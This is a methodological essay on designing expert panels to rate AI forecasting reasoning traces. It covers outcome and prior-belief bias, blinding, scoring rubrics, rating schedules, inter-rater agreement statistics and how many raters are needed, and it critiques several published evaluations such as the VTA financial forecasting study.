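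Telling raters to ignore the outcome is not enough to keep it from affecting their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven who said no rated decisions higher when they succeeded. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had also rated the successful decisions higher.

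Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a larger effect. Successful decisions scored 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than failed ones, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the successes 0.64 standard deviations higher. A difference in design probably explains much of the increase over the original. The original students rated both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, whereas each person in the replication saw only one version. People who rate traces on resolved questions also see only one version, since each question has only one outcome.

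Researchers can't test whether well-reasoned forecasts are more accurate by using ratings that already depend on whether the forecasts came true. There is still a reasonable case for using outcomes, because an outcome can be informative when the judge doesn't know everything that the decision maker knew, as Baron and Hershey accept. If a rater can't check a model's evidence, a single forecast that came true is a sign that the evidence was good, but only a small one.

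The best way to hide the outcome from experts is to collect their ratings before the question resolves. For questions that have already resolved, the organisers should ask each expert whether they know the answer and leave out the ratings of those who do. Experts may also learn the outcome while checking facts. An economist who searches for Marland's record of rate cuts, for example, may find out what the bank did on 18 March. Alur and colleagues describe how hard it is to keep later news out of the search results that forecasting models get, and people who use a search engine will have the same trouble. A fact sheet with sources from before the forecast date makes most of these searches unnecessary.

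### Raters' own opinions

Experts usually have a view on the question before they read any trace, and that view may affect their scores. The best-known study of this effect among scientists is Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler compiled a mailing list of scientists from parapsychological and sceptical organisations, two groups with opposite views on extrasensory perception. The scientists' prior beliefs influenced how good they thought the evidence was.

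Peer reviewers have the same weakness. In *Publication Prejudices*, 75 journal reviewers assessed manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. Expertise may make this bias worse. Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported in a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced evaluations of the results, particularly among the scientists.

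Some of this influence is legitimate. An economist with good reasons to think a rate cut is unlikely should look hard at a trace that predicts one. But the influence also makes scores depend on who is on the panel. Suppose experts deduct half a point for every 25 percentage points between a trace's forecast and their own. An expert who thinks the chance of a cut is 20% deducts about one point from Trace A, which forecasts 72%, and nothing from Trace B, which forecasts 20%. An expert who thinks the chance is 70% deducts almost nothing from Trace A and one point from Trace B. If the panel has one of each, the effects roughly cancel out, but a panel of three experts who all think 20% gives Trace B an advantage of about one point before anyone considers its reasoning.

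Experts can't be blinded to their own opinions, but the organisers can measure those opinions. Raters should write down their own probability for each question before they read the first trace on it, because a persuasive trace may change their minds. The organisers can then estimate how much a rater's disagreement with a model's forecast lowers the score. They should publish the results with and without an adjustment for this effect, since the adjustment also removes some deserved criticism. Once the questions resolve, the organisers can also check whether the raters forecast any better than the models they rated.

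### Hiding the forecast and other people's scores

Hiding the model's forecast makes it harder for raters to score a trace by how much they agree with the forecast. But it also prevents them from judging whether the forecast follows from the reasoning.

Scoring in two stages avoids most of this. Raters first see the trace without its final probability and score everything else. After those scores are locked, they see the probability and judge whether it follows from the reasoning. Between the stages, they could also write down the probability they think the reasoning supports. If three experts read Trace B and write 18%, 20% and 22%, its forecast of 20% follows well. If they write 10%, 35% and 60% for another trace, that trace's text doesn't support any particular number.

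This blinding will never hide the forecast completely. With its last figure removed, Trace B still gives a base rate of 25% followed by the words "Shade down", so the panel can tell that the forecast is below 25%. Deleting those words too would remove part of the reasoning that the panel is meant to judge.

Organisers can easily hide raters' scores from one another. If experts can see the score a respected colleague gave a trace, some will move their own scores towards it, and their agreement will no longer show that they reached the same judgement independently. They can still discuss their disagreements later, as long as the organisers keep the original scores.

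### One trace at a time or two side by side

Raters can score each trace separately or choose between two. Choosing removes the effect of differences in strictness, since an expert whose scores average 2.5 and one whose scores average 4 may still prefer the same trace. But a preference doesn't show whether either trace is good, and a mediocre trace can look impressive next to a terrible one. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as models are added. With m models, each question has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three models and 45 for ten.

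Both methods should present the traces in random order. Suppose that experts who find two traces equally good pick the one on the left 55% of the time. A model whose traces always appeared on the left would then win 55% of its comparisons with an equally good model. Random placement doesn't remove the experts' bias, but it stops the bias from favoring any one model.

Language models can also be swayed by the order of the options, so Wen and colleagues gave each model every pair twice, with the ideas swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing gets 25% under this rule, so the system's 64.4% is more impressive compared with the experts' 48.9%, because the experts answered only once. Asking people twice works less well because they remember the first time, but a panel can show one order to half its raters and the reverse to the other half.

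### A published rating form

In *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SciReasoner, a model that predicts the properties of proteins, molecules and crystals. They had experts compare its reasoning traces with those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a double-blind evaluation, and published the form the experts used. The traces concern scientific facts rather than future events, but much of the form would suit forecasts.

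For each item, the expert gets the original prompt, two traces labelled Model A and Model B, both final answers and a fact sheet. The fact sheet contains the correct answer and details that help with checking. For a crystal with seven atoms, numbered 0 to 6, it points out that any mention of an atom numbered 7 or higher is a fabrication. The expert then scores both traces from 1 to 10 on five axes:

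- **Evidence grounding:** whether the facts that the trace cites from the prompt are really there.
- **Domain plausibility:** whether its scientific inferences make sense, given the correct answer and standard knowledge.
- **Target alignment:** whether its conclusion falls in the right range or category.
- **Coherence:** whether the evidence leads to the conclusion without contradictions or padding.
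- **Hallucination:** whether it makes fabricated or overly specific claims.

Experts don't pick these scores by feel. They label the faults they find as minor (a local slip), major (such as a broken link between evidence and conclusion) or critical (a fabrication), and look up the score in a table:

| Faults found on the axis | Score |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical faults, or a main conclusion that depends on a fabrication | 1 |
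| One critical fault and at least one major fault | 2 |
| One critical fault, no major faults | 3 |
| No critical faults, but four or more, three, two or one major | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Only minor faults: four or more, three, two or one | 6, 7, 8 or 9 |
| No faults, and at least one claim that the expert confirmed | 10 |
| No claim that the expert could check | Not applicable |

Without the last row, an expert who finds nothing to check has to invent a score, often a middling one, which looks the same as a considered judgment that the trace is average.

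After scoring the axes, the expert rates each trace against what they would expect from an expert, on a five-level scale from "significantly falls short" to "significantly exceeds". They also compare the two traces on a five-option scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and give their confidence from 1 to 10 with a written note. A panel could use the confidence ratings to check whether its results hold without the least confident experts, provided it sets the cut-off before looking at the scores.

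Counting faults makes it easy to see why two experts disagree. It would also have given Trace A a 1 for hallucination, however well the trace reads, because its forecast of 72% depends on an invented base rate. But the method ignores how many claims a trace makes, so a trace with forty claims and four minor slips gets a 6, while a trace with one correct claim gets a 10. A forecasting panel would need a separate score for depth to avoid penalising thoroughness.

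Experts rated SciReasoner's trace as better in 94% of the 177 judgements that Tang and colleagues counted as reliable, and as equal in another 4%. SciReasoner's average score was 8.7, compared with 4.3 for DeepSeek.

The blinding had weaknesses, though. The experts saw the correct answers, and one of the three tasks was to work out which chemicals would produce a given molecule. On that task, SciReasoner matched the reference answer 72% of the time in benchmark tests, and DeepSeek 15%. It is therefore hard to tell how much the experts preferred SciReasoner for its reasoning and how much for its correct answers. The printed items also include comments on the traces as prompts for the expert, and some are close to verdicts, such as "no concrete fabricated entity is apparent" for Model A and "longer speculative discussion" for Model B. Model A has the better answer in all three printed items.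 If A was the same system throughout, the experts could soon have worked out which label to trust.

To use the form for forecasts, a panel would have to replace the correct answer on the fact sheet with what was known on the day of the forecast. It would also have to drop target alignment, because that criterion rewards being right. The panel could instead rate whether the probability follows from the reasoning.

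### A worked schedule

Suppose 3 models each forecast 60 questions, and 3 of a panel's 9 experts rate each trace. That makes 60 × 3 × 3 = 540 ratings, or 60 per expert. At six minutes a trace, each expert needs six hours.

The simplest plan is to divide the experts into three fixed trios and give each trio 20 questions. But if one trio's scores are low, nobody can tell whether its members are strict or its traces were poor, because no expert outside the trio has rated them. It is better to change the trios in every session:

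| Session | Questions and experts | Questions and experts | Questions and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5: experts 1, 2, 3 | 6–10: experts 4, 5, 6 | 11–15: experts 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 16–20: experts 1, 4, 7 | 21–25: experts 2, 5, 8 | 26–30: experts 3, 6, 9 |
| 3 | 31–35: experts 1, 5, 9 | 36–40: experts 2, 6, 7 | 41–45: experts 3, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 46–50: experts 1, 6, 8 | 51–55: experts 2, 4, 9 | 56–60: experts 3, 5, 7 |

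Each expert rates 15 traces in each 90-minute session and shares exactly five questions with every other expert. The organisers should shuffle the questions before numbering them, so that no session is entirely about one topic, such as elections. The plan assumes that all nine experts can handle all the questions. If some know only economics and others only politics, each group needs its own smaller rotation.

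Each expert rates all three models on every question they get, so a strict expert lowers the scores of all three. The order of the models should vary from question to question. Three models can appear in six orders, and the panel rates 180 sets of three traces (9 experts with 20 questions each), so each order can appear 30 times.

Each expert needs at least six hours, plus an hour to write down their own forecasts (perhaps three minutes per question) and another hour to practice. That comes to eight hours each and 72 for the panel, which costs $7,200 at $100 an hour. Someone also has to prepare 60 fact sheets.

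Six minutes per trace may also be too short. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the researchers took 9.1 minutes to choose between two ideas and give a reason. At that pace, rating 60 traces takes just over nine hours. If only six hours are available, cutting the questions to 36, three for each trio, would be better than hurrying the experts. Each expert would then rate 36 traces in about five and a half hours, with time to look up a base rate.

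## How far experts agree, and how many are needed

In the schedule for nine experts, three rate each trace. Whether three is enough depends on how similar their scores would be. One economist is enough if any economist would give Trace A a 1 for accuracy, but if the score depends mainly on who reads the trace, even the result from three experts will depend a lot on which three were chosen.

### Measuring agreement

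The simplest measure of agreement is how often two experts give the same score, but it doesn't correct for chance. If each expert scores at random, giving a 5 to 90% of traces and a 4 to the rest, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this when two people sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

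Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Basic kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether the two scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Weighted versions give more weight to larger gaps.

*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters and allows for missing scores, which suits a panel whose members each rate only some of the traces:

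alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In one common version, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two experts' scores for the same trace. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool, whichever traces they belong to. Alpha therefore falls when nearly all the scores are 4 or 5, as in the second set here:

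| Trace | Mixed traces (experts 1, 2) | Good traces (experts 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Second | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Third | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Fourth | 2, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected disagreement | 3.29 | 0.57 |
| Alpha | 0.85 | 0.13 |

In both sets, the experts agree on two traces and differ by one point on the other two. But in the second set, their disagreements are almost as large as the differences between the traces. A low alpha can mean that the experts are inconsistent or that the traces are similar, and alpha alone doesn't show which.

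The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between traces:

ICC = T / (T + R + E)

T is the variance between traces, R is the variance in strictness between experts, and E is the remaining variance, such as that from an expert's reaction to a particular trace. If T is 0.3, R is 0.2 and E is 0.5, the ICC is 0.30. Some researchers leave out R, because an expert who is strict with everyone can still rank traces well. Leaving it out here would raise the ICC to 0.375, so it matters which version a paper reports. Like alpha, the ICC is low when the traces are similar.

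*Kendall's W* measures only whether experts put the traces in the same order. Each expert ranks the traces, and the ranks of each trace are added up. With m experts, n traces and S as the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W measures whether experts rank the traces in the same order, even if their scores differ. Suppose one expert scores three traces 1, 2 and 3, a second scores them 2, 3 and 4, and a third scores them 3, 4 and 5. W is 1, the maximum, although no two experts gave any trace the same score. The ICC for these scores is 0.50 and alpha is 0.33. W is also not corrected for chance, so random rankings by m experts give an average W of 1/m, or 0.33 for three experts.

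Ignoring differences in how high or low experts tend to score does little harm if every expert rates every model on the same questions, but it matters if the panel wants to say that a model's reasoning traces deserve a 4.

### Three measurements

Agreement can be close to zero even with a shared rubric. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) had five people score five models' answers to questions about the annual reports of seven large technology companies. Mohsin calls the raters experts, but their backgrounds were in engineering and language processing, not finance. Across the models, alpha ranged from −0.07 to 0.11 for clarity, from 0.01 to 0.13 for relevance, and from −0.05 to 0.10 for factual accuracy.

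Part of the explanation is that the scores hardly varied, with the models' overall averages all between 3.92 and 4.08. Mohsin also calculated alpha separately for each model, so differences between models couldn't raise it. The sample may also be smaller than the 5,250 ratings Mohsin counts. All except three of the 125 printed averages are multiples of 1/21, and there were 21 company reports, which suggests that each rater gave a model one score per report, not one per answer.

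The same raters agreed much more about the models than about single traces. For conciseness, alpha was no higher than 0.05 within any model, yet all five raters gave Gemini the lowest average and DeepSeek the highest or joint highest, and W for their rankings of the five models was 0.80. Raters may agree that Gemini is wordy even if they disagree about which of its answers is the wordiest. W for the clarity rankings was only 0.38, compared with about 0.20 expected by chance. A panel that wants to compare models should therefore measure agreement about models as well as about single traces.

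*CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) reports a much wider range of agreement. Three reviewers (a clinician, an AI researcher and a biomedical researcher) rated 15 scientific hypotheses from a language model without knowing how the model worked. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0.93 for scientific soundness, 0.56 for usefulness, 0.50 for novelty and 0.45 for overall quality. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with so few hypotheses, rough 95% intervals would run from 0.84 to 0.97 for soundness and from 0.13 to 0.74 for overall quality. So the reviewers probably did agree more about soundness, but the result for overall quality shows little more than that agreement was above chance.

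The third case comes closest to forecasting. *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes weather forecasts. Three meteorologists read 100 claims from forecast reports and judged whether another report on the same weather supported, refuted or was neutral about each claim. They didn't know which reports came from people and which from models.

| Pair of meteorologists | Same label | Cohen's kappa | Not opposite labels |
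|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 48% | 0.22 | 90% |
| 1 and 3 | 46% | 0.21 | 86% |
| 2 and 3 | 57% | 0.31 | 89% |

The last column makes agreement look highest because it counts two ratings as disagreeing only when one is "supported" and the other is "refuted". Two people who picked among the three labels at random, with equal probability, would avoid that combination 78% of the time. The kappas are low, and they are a better guide to how far the experts agree.

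None of these raters scored forecasting traces for clarity, depth, accuracy, coherence and relevance. A panel can use their results to plan for good and bad cases, but not to predict what its own experts will do.

### Why some ratings agree better than others

The soundness ratings in Bouras's study fit the natural expectation that experts agree more about facts than about taste. But the meteorologists often disagreed, although they were also judging facts, one small claim at a time. This is probably because it was hard to decide what counted as support. For example, one of the system's reports puts an area of low pressure over the northern Plains, while the human report mentions only a cold front arriving there. One careful reader could count the cold front as support for the system's claim, while another could decide that the human report doesn't address it.

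Narrower questions can help experts agree. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) gave raters a list of the legal issues in each case and had them judge a trace issue by issue. Agreement among the human experts was excellent. For the question about Marland, an item might be "states that the bank cut its rate at 6 of 24 such meetings", and two economists could hardly disagree about whether a trace does this. But a trace gets no credit for a good argument that the list's author didn't think of.

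Experts tend to agree less on broad judgements, because these combine several criteria. The clinician and the AI researcher may agree that a hypothesis is sound and still differ about its overall quality, because one cares more about usefulness and the other about novelty. Training doesn't always resolve such disagreements. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, in which raters compare their scores and agree on how to interpret the scale, kappa was still only 0.45 to 0.64.

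The same two people can also agree well on one criterion and badly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated language models' emotional support on three qualities, with a kappa of 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The interval for "Endorse" ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so agreement on it could still be fairly good.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when experts usually agree, if nearly all their scores are the same. For *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax law experts scored a model's summaries of Italian court decisions from 1 to 5. Most averages were close to 5. On the form of the summaries, the experts gave the same score in 22 of 28 cases (79%). The published averages imply that one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different ones, and all other scores were 5. Kappa for these scores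 is −0.11.

The researchers preferred Gwet's AC2, a statistic that stays stable when most scores are the same, and it came to 0.98 for the same ratings. Both figures are correct because the experts agreed that nearly all the summaries were well written, but there was no summary they agreed was less than perfect. AC2 is therefore useful for checking whether traces meet a standard. Kappa, alpha or the ICC is more useful for ranking good traces, because these statistics show whether the scores can separate one trace from another.

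### Lessons from intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies were rating written reasoning on a rubric long before anyone rated language models. Congress demanded explicit standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out these standards for both writing and evaluating reports. Evaluators use a separate rating scale from poor to excellent. Its criteria include the handling of uncertainty, the analysis of alternatives and clear logic, which overlap with what a forecasting panel would call depth and coherence.

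Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested how consistently people apply this scale. Their 15 raters were humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays, not intelligence analysts. After two hours of training, each rated the same 64 reports over four days. The reports dealt with invented intelligence problems that contained all the information needed to solve them, so the reports should be easier to judge than a forecast of a real event.

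The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater's total score was 0.37. For the average of three raters it was 0.61, and for the average of all fifteen it was 0.90. Similarity among the reports doesn't seem to explain the low figure for one rater, since users of the platform where the reports were written also scored 40 of them, and those scores ranged from 10 to 85 out of 100.

Removing one criterion, the effective use of visual information, raised the ICC about as much as doubling the number of raters. The criterion had little to do with these problems. The ICC for three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76 without it, compared with 0.77 for six raters who used the full scale. A panel could use a trial round to find such a criterion, but it shouldn't drop every criterion that causes disagreement, since accuracy might be one of them.

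In a focus group afterwards, raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Others found that the descriptions of adjacent levels overlapped, or that a report that did well on one criterion automatically did well on another. Van Gelder (2019) points out in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that one standard covers sources, data and methods with a single score. Prophet Arena's scheme has the same problem.

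Training may improve agreement, but the evidence leaves this uncertain. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes two earlier experiments with postgraduates. The ICC for three raters was 0.29 without training and 0.61 with a 45-minute exercise in which small groups agreed on scores for a practice report. But the 95% intervals were very wide, from −0.33 to 0.65 without training and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it. The researchers had also chosen the reports for the second experiment because raters had disagreed most about them in the first, so some improvement was likely even without training.

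The exercise seemed to improve agreement most on uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual information. Raters still disagreed substantially about sources, logic and the accuracy of judgements, which are arguably the most important criteria.

In the same experiments, agreement depended on how the panel combined its scores. Adding up the criteria gave the ICCs of 0.29 and 0.61. Under a second, rule-based method, a report could reach a given level only if it did well enough on every criterion, and the ICCs for three raters were about 0 and 0.49. Capping a trace's overall score when its accuracy is 1 could lower agreement in the same way.

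### How many experts

Averaging several experts' scores helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. Let r be the reliability of one expert's score, measured by the ICC. If the total variance is 1, then r of it comes from the traces and 1 − r is error. Averaging k experts leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the average is:

reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

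The Spearman-Brown formula fits the intelligence study well. From a single-rater ICC of 0.366, it predicts ICCs of 0.54 for two raters, 0.63 for three, 0.78 for six and 0.90 for fifteen. The measured values were 0.50, 0.61, 0.77 and 0.90.

Researchers often aim for a reliability of about 0.80. The number of experts this takes varies enormously:

| Reliability of one expert | With 3 experts | With 5 experts | With 10 experts | Experts needed for 0.80 |
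|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 76 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.37 (intelligence reports) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 0.45 (hypotheses, overall quality) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.93 (hypotheses, soundness) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

When agreement is around 0.05, which is typical of Mohsin's results, adding experts is impractical, and the money would be better spent on improved anchors, a fact sheet or a wider range of traces. When agreement is around 0.30, three experts per trace are too few for a reliable score on any one trace, but they may be enough to compare models over many questions.

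The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, so a shared preference, such as one for long traces, raises the estimated reliability. It also assumes that new experts are about as good as the first ones. Adding generalists after the specialists run out may therefore improve reliability less than the table indicates.

### Raters and questions both add error

Most panels want to know which of two models reasons better, and by how much. Suppose every expert rates both models on every question. The estimated difference between the models then has three sources of error:

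- **Raters:** some experts like one model's style more than others do.
- **Questions:** one model may do better on elections and worse on interest rates.
- **Residual:** an expert may react in an unusual way to one particular pair of traces.

If the variances of the difference are 0.09 across raters, 0.25 across questions and 0.5 for the residual, the standard error is:

standard error = √(0.09/raters + 0.25/questions + 0.5/(raters × questions))

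With five raters and 50 questions, the standard error of the difference between the models is √(0.018 + 0.005 + 0.002) = 0.158. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models would have to differ by about 0.3 points before the panel could be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't zero, and by somewhat more because there are only five raters.

Doubling the number of questions to 100 reduces the standard error only to 0.147, while doubling the number of raters to ten reduces it to 0.122. The variance across raters is smaller than the variance across questions, but it adds more to the standard error because it is divided by the 5 raters, whereas the variance across questions is divided by the 50 questions. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the standard error with five raters would be 0.134.

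A common mistake is to treat all 250 comparisons as independent. With a total variance of 0.84, this gives a standard error of √(0.84/250) = 0.058, just over a third of the correct value. A panel that made this mistake could announce a clear winner when five different experts might well have preferred the other model.

Resampling the data many times shows how much the result varies. In the tax-law study, the researchers resampled whole court decisions rather than single issues, because issues from the same decision resemble each other. A forecasting panel should resample both whole questions and experts for the same reason.

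The calculation also supports spreading the work over more people. In the schedule with nine experts and 60 questions, each expert rates only 20 questions. With the variances above, the standard error is √(0.09/9 + 0.25/60 + 0.5/180) = 0.130. If three experts rated all 60 questions, the number of ratings would be the same, but the standard error would be 0.192. Cutting the schedule to 36 questions would give the nine experts more time for each trace and raise the standard error only from 0.130 to 0.147, which seems acceptable.

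These variances are illustrative, and a panel has to estimate its own from a pilot. If its experts all prefer one model to the same degree but the models' relative performance varies a lot by topic, adding questions would help more than adding experts. The rater term also disappears if the panel wants to describe only its own five members' views. The standard error for five raters and 50 questions would then be 0.084, but the result wouldn't apply to economists in general.

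### Scores as ordered categories

All of these calculations assume that scores are evenly spaced, so that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The anchors for accuracy make this doubtful. Moving from 1 to 3 rules out a false claim central to the forecast, which probably matters more to a user than ruling out lesser errors by moving from 3 to 5. Averages also hide how the scores are spread. A model that always scores 3 has the same average as one that scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half, though few people would want to rely on the second.

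An *ordinal model* uses only the order of the scores. In a common version, the chance that an expert gives a trace more than c points is:

log(P(score > c) / P(score ≤ c)) = quality − strictness − step(c)

Quality is a property of the trace, strictness is how strict the expert is, and step(c) is how hard it is to get from a rating of c to c + 1. The analysis estimates the four steps from the data, so they needn't be equal.

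The difference is greatest near the top of the scale. Suppose half of a model's traces get a 5 and the rest get a 4, and a better model's quality is one unit higher. The better model gets a 5 on 73% of its traces, and its average is 0.23 higher. If the first model already gets a 5 on 90% of its traces, the same improvement raises the share to 96% and the average by only 0.06, so comparing averages would make it look about a quarter as large.

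This ordinal model assumes that experts differ only in overall strictness. But some people avoid 1 and 5, so a more flexible version can give each expert their own steps between points on the scale. With 60 ratings per expert, it could estimate those steps only roughly. When scores are well spread over the scale, averages and ordinal models will usually rank the language models the same way, so a panel can report averages and use the ordinal model as a check. If the two disagree, the panel should tell readers that the result depends on how far apart the points on the scale are.

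### Noise or a real difference of view

The usual statistics count every disagreement as error, but experts disagree for different reasons. Suppose one economist gives Trace A a 4 for accuracy and another gives it a 1. If the first didn't look up the bank's record, the 4 is a mistake, and the panel can correct it. Now suppose both have checked everything but disagree about depth. One gives the trace a 5, believing that a fall in mortgage lending makes this central bank more likely to cut rates. The other gives it a 2, believing that the bank responds only to inflation. The average of 3.5 represents neither view, and more checking won't bring the scores together.

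A panel can estimate how much of the disagreement is stable by having experts rate some traces again a few weeks later. Suppose an expert's two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, but different experts' scores correlate at only 0.3. Then roughly 30% of the variance is shared among the experts, 50% reflects each expert's consistent personal views, and 20% is noise. Telling the experts to be more careful would then achieve little.

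Experts can disagree consistently for bad reasons, as when one of them always rewards long traces. Written comments explaining the scores help to separate such disagreements from legitimate ones. The US intelligence scale requires raters to comment on each score, and a forecasting panel could ask for a one-sentence explanation whenever two experts differ by two points or more.

Experts may also understand a criterion differently, and discussion is the right way to fix that. The two tax lawyers first read ten decisions together, then scored ten more separately, compared the results and rewrote their guidelines before the real ratings began. But calibration can go too far. If the organisers taught every economist to give credit for the argument about mortgage lending, alpha would rise without the ratings becoming more valid, and the ratings would no longer show that economists disagree about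 how the bank behaves.

Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among the experts. When they have checked the facts and still disagree, a panel can report that four economists gave the trace a 5 for depth and two gave it a 2, with their reasons, instead of reporting the average of 4.

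## Studies in which panels rated forecasting models

In *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis*, Koa, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 finance professionals score share-price forecasts and the reasoning behind them from 1 to 5 on five criteria: clarity, depth, accuracy, coherence and relevance. Other studies have used fewer experts, different criteria or a yes-or-no check.

### Finance professionals and the five criteria

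Technical analysis predicts share prices from past prices and trading volumes instead of from news about the company. Analysts summarise these data as indicators. One of them, the relative strength index (RSI), compares recent gains with recent losses:

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + average gain / average loss)

If the average gain is twice the average loss, the index is about 67. Many analysts read a value above 70 as a sign that a share is "overbought", meaning its price has risen too fast and may fall back.

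Koa and colleagues built a system called Verbal Technical Analysis (VTA) to reason about such indicators. A program calculates them, and a small language model uses them to write a reasoning trace and a rough price forecast for the next ten trading days. During training, the model earned higher rewards for forecasts closer to the actual prices, so it didn't learn to please expert readers. A separate forecasting model produces the final forecast, partly from the rough one.

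The experts compared VTA with two general models, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1. They saw each model's forecast and trace but not its name, and they rated 15 randomly selected samples. VTA had the highest average on all five criteria. The researchers tested the differences with paired t-tests. The lower the p-value, the harder it is to attribute a difference to chance:

| Criterion | VTA and GPT-4.1 mini | VTA and DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1 |
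|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.077 | 0.002 | 0.056 |
| Depth | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| Accuracy | 0.000004 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |
| Coherence | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.69 |

The evidence for VTA's lead was much stronger on depth, accuracy and relevance than on clarity and coherence. This counts against a strong halo effect, since experts who just liked VTA's traces would probably have raised the traces' clarity scores as much as the others. VTA was in ten of these comparisons, so a cautious reader might want a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By that standard, its leads over GPT-4.1 mini on clarity and coherence are not significant.

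However, the definitions of the criteria favoured VTA. Koa and colleagues defined depth as how well the reasoning uses explicit financial or technical indicators, and relevance as how directly it links those indicators to the forecast. VTA's prompt included the calculated indicators, whereas the researchers describe the other two models only as reasoning about the price series. A model without indicators could hardly score well for depth, even if its explanation was good. The ratings therefore show that finance professionals valued VTA's use of indicators, but not that VTA reasons better than DeepSeek-R1 in general.

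Accuracy meant how precisely a trace interprets and describes its indicators, a narrower meaning than in the Marland example. The researchers mention showing the experts only forecasts and text. Without the underlying figures, an expert can judge whether an RSI of 75 means "overbought", but can't check whether the RSI was 75. In one published trace, an indicator of where the price stands within its recent range suggests that the share is overbought, but the trace also puts the price within the lower Bollinger band, well below the recent average. These readings conflict if they cover the same period, and an expert would need the figures to find out whether they do.

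The final forecast also depends only loosely on the text. The forecasting model takes three numbers from the rough forecast: its maximum, minimum and mean. As Koa and colleagues describe it, the system then calculates a weighted average:

final forecast = 0.1 × forecast that uses the three numbers + 0.9 × forecast that doesn't

The forecasts got worse when the researchers made the language model leave out certain indicators, so the reasoning does have some influence on them. But an expert who gave VTA a 5 for relevance was praising how well the language model's text related to a forecast that came mostly from another model.

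The p-values don't show how large VTA's leads were. For depth, the p-value against GPT-4.1 mini was 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the test compared the 25 experts' averages, the mean lead was about 1.9 times its standard deviation across experts. If it compared 375 pairs of single scores (25 experts each rating 15 samples), the mean lead was about 0.3 times the standard deviation across pairs. Koa and colleagues don't say which comparison they used, and they don't report inter-rater agreement.

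With so many experts, the small number of samples is probably the bigger weakness. Suppose that all 25 experts rated the same 15 samples, and that the variances are the same as in the earlier example with five raters and 50 questions. The standard error of the difference between two models is then:

√(0.09/25 + 0.25/15 + 0.5/375) = 0.147

Doubling the number of experts would lower it only to 0.138, but doubling the number of samples would lower it to 0.112. In the earlier example, extra raters helped more.

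The experts came from organisations such as JPMorgan, UBS and Allianz Global Investors, but also from management consultancies, the price-comparison website Check24 and the palm oil producer SD Guthrie. All had professional experience analysing financial markets, though the researchers don't say how many used technical analysis. The organisations also included the Asian Institute of Digital Finance, which helped fund the research.

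In written comments, some experts praised VTA for using a variety of indicators to "create a coherent story". Others wanted bullet points or explicit thresholds for the indicators. Thresholds would be more useful than bullet points because they would make a trace easier to check.

Koa and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 1,000 traces on the same criteria. It scored VTA much higher than GPT-4.1 mini on depth (4.14 against 1.87) but only slightly higher on clarity (4.21 against 4.06), which fits the pattern in the experts' ratings. It scored DeepSeek-R1 half a point higher than GPT-4.1 mini overall (3.43 against 2.93), whereas the experts' overall scores for these two general models did not differ significantly (p = 0.85).

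### Two smaller expert panels

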